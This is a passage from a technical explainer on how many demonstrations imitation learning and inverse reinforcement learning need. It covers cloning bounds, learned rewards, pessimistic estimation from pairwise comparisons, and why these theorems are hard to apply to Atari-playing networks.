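The H² arises because an early mistake can leave the agent in unfamiliar states for the rest of the game. There are H chances to make such a mistake, and each may reduce the total reward by up to H. Asking the expert doesn't help in the worst case, since the agent can still reach a state it has never asked about.

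Knowing how the game responds does help, because the learner can predict where its moves will lead. The method of Rajaraman and colleagues copies the expert in recorded states. In other states, it chooses actions that bring its overall pattern of play close to the expert's. In the example, the method needs 10,000 recordings instead of 100,000 to limit the loss to 10.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the H² depends on letting the expert follow a separate rule at each time step. A neural network normally uses the same weights throughout the game. For cloning that maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions, they prove

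lost return ≤ 8R × log(2M/δ) / N

R is the largest possible total reward in a game, M is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The expert must be one of the M policies and must not choose at random.

This formula depends on the game's length, H, only through R and M. If the only reward is 1 for a win, then R = 1, and a long game needs no more demonstrations than a short one for the same M. If every move can earn 1, then R = H, and the number needed grows in proportion to H. If there is also a separate rule for each time step, log M grows with H too, so the number needed again grows as H².

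Foster and colleagues checked this by cloning trained agents on the Atari game BeamRider and on a simulated walking robot, with games of different lengths. After they scaled the rewards for length, longer games did not increase the loss.

For experts who vary their actions, as good poker players do, the general bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

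Asking the expert during play can reduce the number of demonstrations needed when the learner needs a separate rule for each time step and mistakes are easy to repair. The bound then depends on the most reward that one wrong move can lose if the expert plays on afterwards, instead of on R. If R is 100 and a wrong move loses at most 1, the learner needs about a hundredth as many demonstrations. When the same network plays every move, Foster and colleagues prove that asking doesn't reduce the number in general. Their theorem doesn't rule out a benefit in every practical case, such as when the network can't represent the expert exactly.

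Most adversarial methods practise in the game without asking the expert anything. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies one that penalises both large rewards and drift from a reference policy. Its bound on the gap between agent and expert shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice games and N is the number of demonstrations. Doubling both numbers halves the bound, even when the expert's actions vary in the same situation. Earlier general guarantees for adversarial imitation required four times as many of each to do this in the worst case. The new gap includes the penalties, so it doesn't measure lost return alone. Zhou and colleagues also point out that practice isn't always necessary, since cloning can succeed without it.

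### When a learned reward adds something to cloning

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study a form of IRL close to the maximum-entropy method. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they prove that the excess mismatch between the expert's play and the learned policy's shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The proof doesn't assume that the recordings cover every state, because the result concerns play in the original game, where a good imitator mostly stays in states the expert visited. The result doesn't ensure that the learned reward is right elsewhere.

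They also prove that in games without random outcomes, this kind of IRL is equivalent to cloning restricted to policies that one of the allowed rewards can explain. For playing that same game, the learned reward helps only through this restriction, which can reduce the number of demonstrations needed if it reflects something true about the game.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about comparing policies. If the expert follows the maximum-entropy model and takes every action with some probability, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities can serve as the reward. This reward gives the same differences in value between policies as any other reward consistent with the expert's behaviour. The result supports testing a clone's log-probabilities as a reward in poker, but only with data that include folds.

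A learned reward has to be correct in more detail if it will be used in a game with different rules. The 2025 paper recovers such a reward by adding outside information about each state, such as the fact that doing nothing earns zero. Its error bound includes a factor of 1/√p, where p is the smallest probability that the expert or the fitted clone gives to any action. This factor is 10 when p is 1% and 100 when p is 0.01%. A very consistent expert, who is easy to clone, can therefore make the reward hard to recover. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a similar factor in its bound for an agent that uses a learned reward in a new environment, and this bound also grows with the square root of the coverage ratio in that environment.

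Demonstrations under different rules, such as a maze game in which the torch goes out, can also help. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose which versions of an environment the expert should demonstrate. They first collect demonstrations in every available version, then ask for more where these would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. In their experiments, this significantly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

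### Comparisons and pessimism

Comparisons have their own coverage problem, because they provide information only about how the two options differ. If both clips in every pair show the agent picking up one key, even thousands of pairs can't reveal what a key is worth.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, with weights fitted by the Bradley-Terry formula. They construct a four-action problem in which an agent that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. On the same data, a *pessimistic* agent judges each policy by the least favourable weights that fit the comparisons reasonably well, and its loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

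The three-part formula for regret explains why pessimism helps. If the pessimistic estimate Ĵ is never above the true return, then Ĵ(learned) − J(learned) can't be positive, which leaves

regret ≤ J(best) − Ĵ(best)

The data now have to cover only the best policy's play, not everything the agent might overrate. In the two-action example, suppose that B appears once in 1,000 recorded moves and A makes up the rest. A simple pessimistic rule subtracts 1/√count from each action's score. A gets 0.8 − 1/√999, or about 0.77, and B gets 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent picks A.

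Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic agent's regret is at most about Λ√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons and Λ is larger when they cover the best policy poorly. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

Pessimism also makes an agent avoid good moves that are rare in the data, as happened with Bayesian REX's cautious estimates on Breakout. Zhu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty can also help choose which pairs people should compare next, namely those whose differences the existing data cover worst.

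### Deep networks and images

These theorems are hard to apply to a network that takes Atari screens as input. In the cloning bound of Foster and colleagues, log M is huge for such a network, because one with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to 2^32,000,000 policies. Even with R = 1, the bound would require about 1.8 billion demonstrations to guarantee a loss below 0.1. Yet IQ-Learn came close to the expert in several games with 20 demonstrations, and plain cloning did so in Pong. The number of possible networks evidently overstates how much these agents had to learn. Finer measures of complexity exist, but to use them, researchers would have to know how they behave for a particular network and game.

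Coverage is also hard to measure on images. Two screens that differ by one pixel are different states, so by an exact count the recordings would cover almost none of the agent's play. A network may treat the two screens alike, which helps if the pixel is part of the background but hurts if it determines whether a shot hits. The linear theories avoid this problem by assuming the right features are already known, but on Atari the network has to learn them from the same limited data.

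The basic bound also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest learned reward. If it doesn't, the middle bracket can be positive, which adds to the regret. The bound covers only the best policy and the final one, so it can't show whether the learned reward will guide an untrained policy through the intermediate stages of training. McKinney and colleagues found this kind of failure with their simulated runner.

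Pessimism also needs an approximation, because nobody can search every set of network weights that fits the data. Zhu and colleagues point to offline learning methods that lower the estimated values of unfamiliar actions, and to penalties for moving away from the original policy. Another option is to train several reward networks and use their lowest score, or their average minus a multiple of their spread. If five networks score B at 1, 0.2, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the lowest score, −0.3, keeps the agent away from B. But networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake, and if all five wrongly score B at 1, both methods also give it a score of 1.
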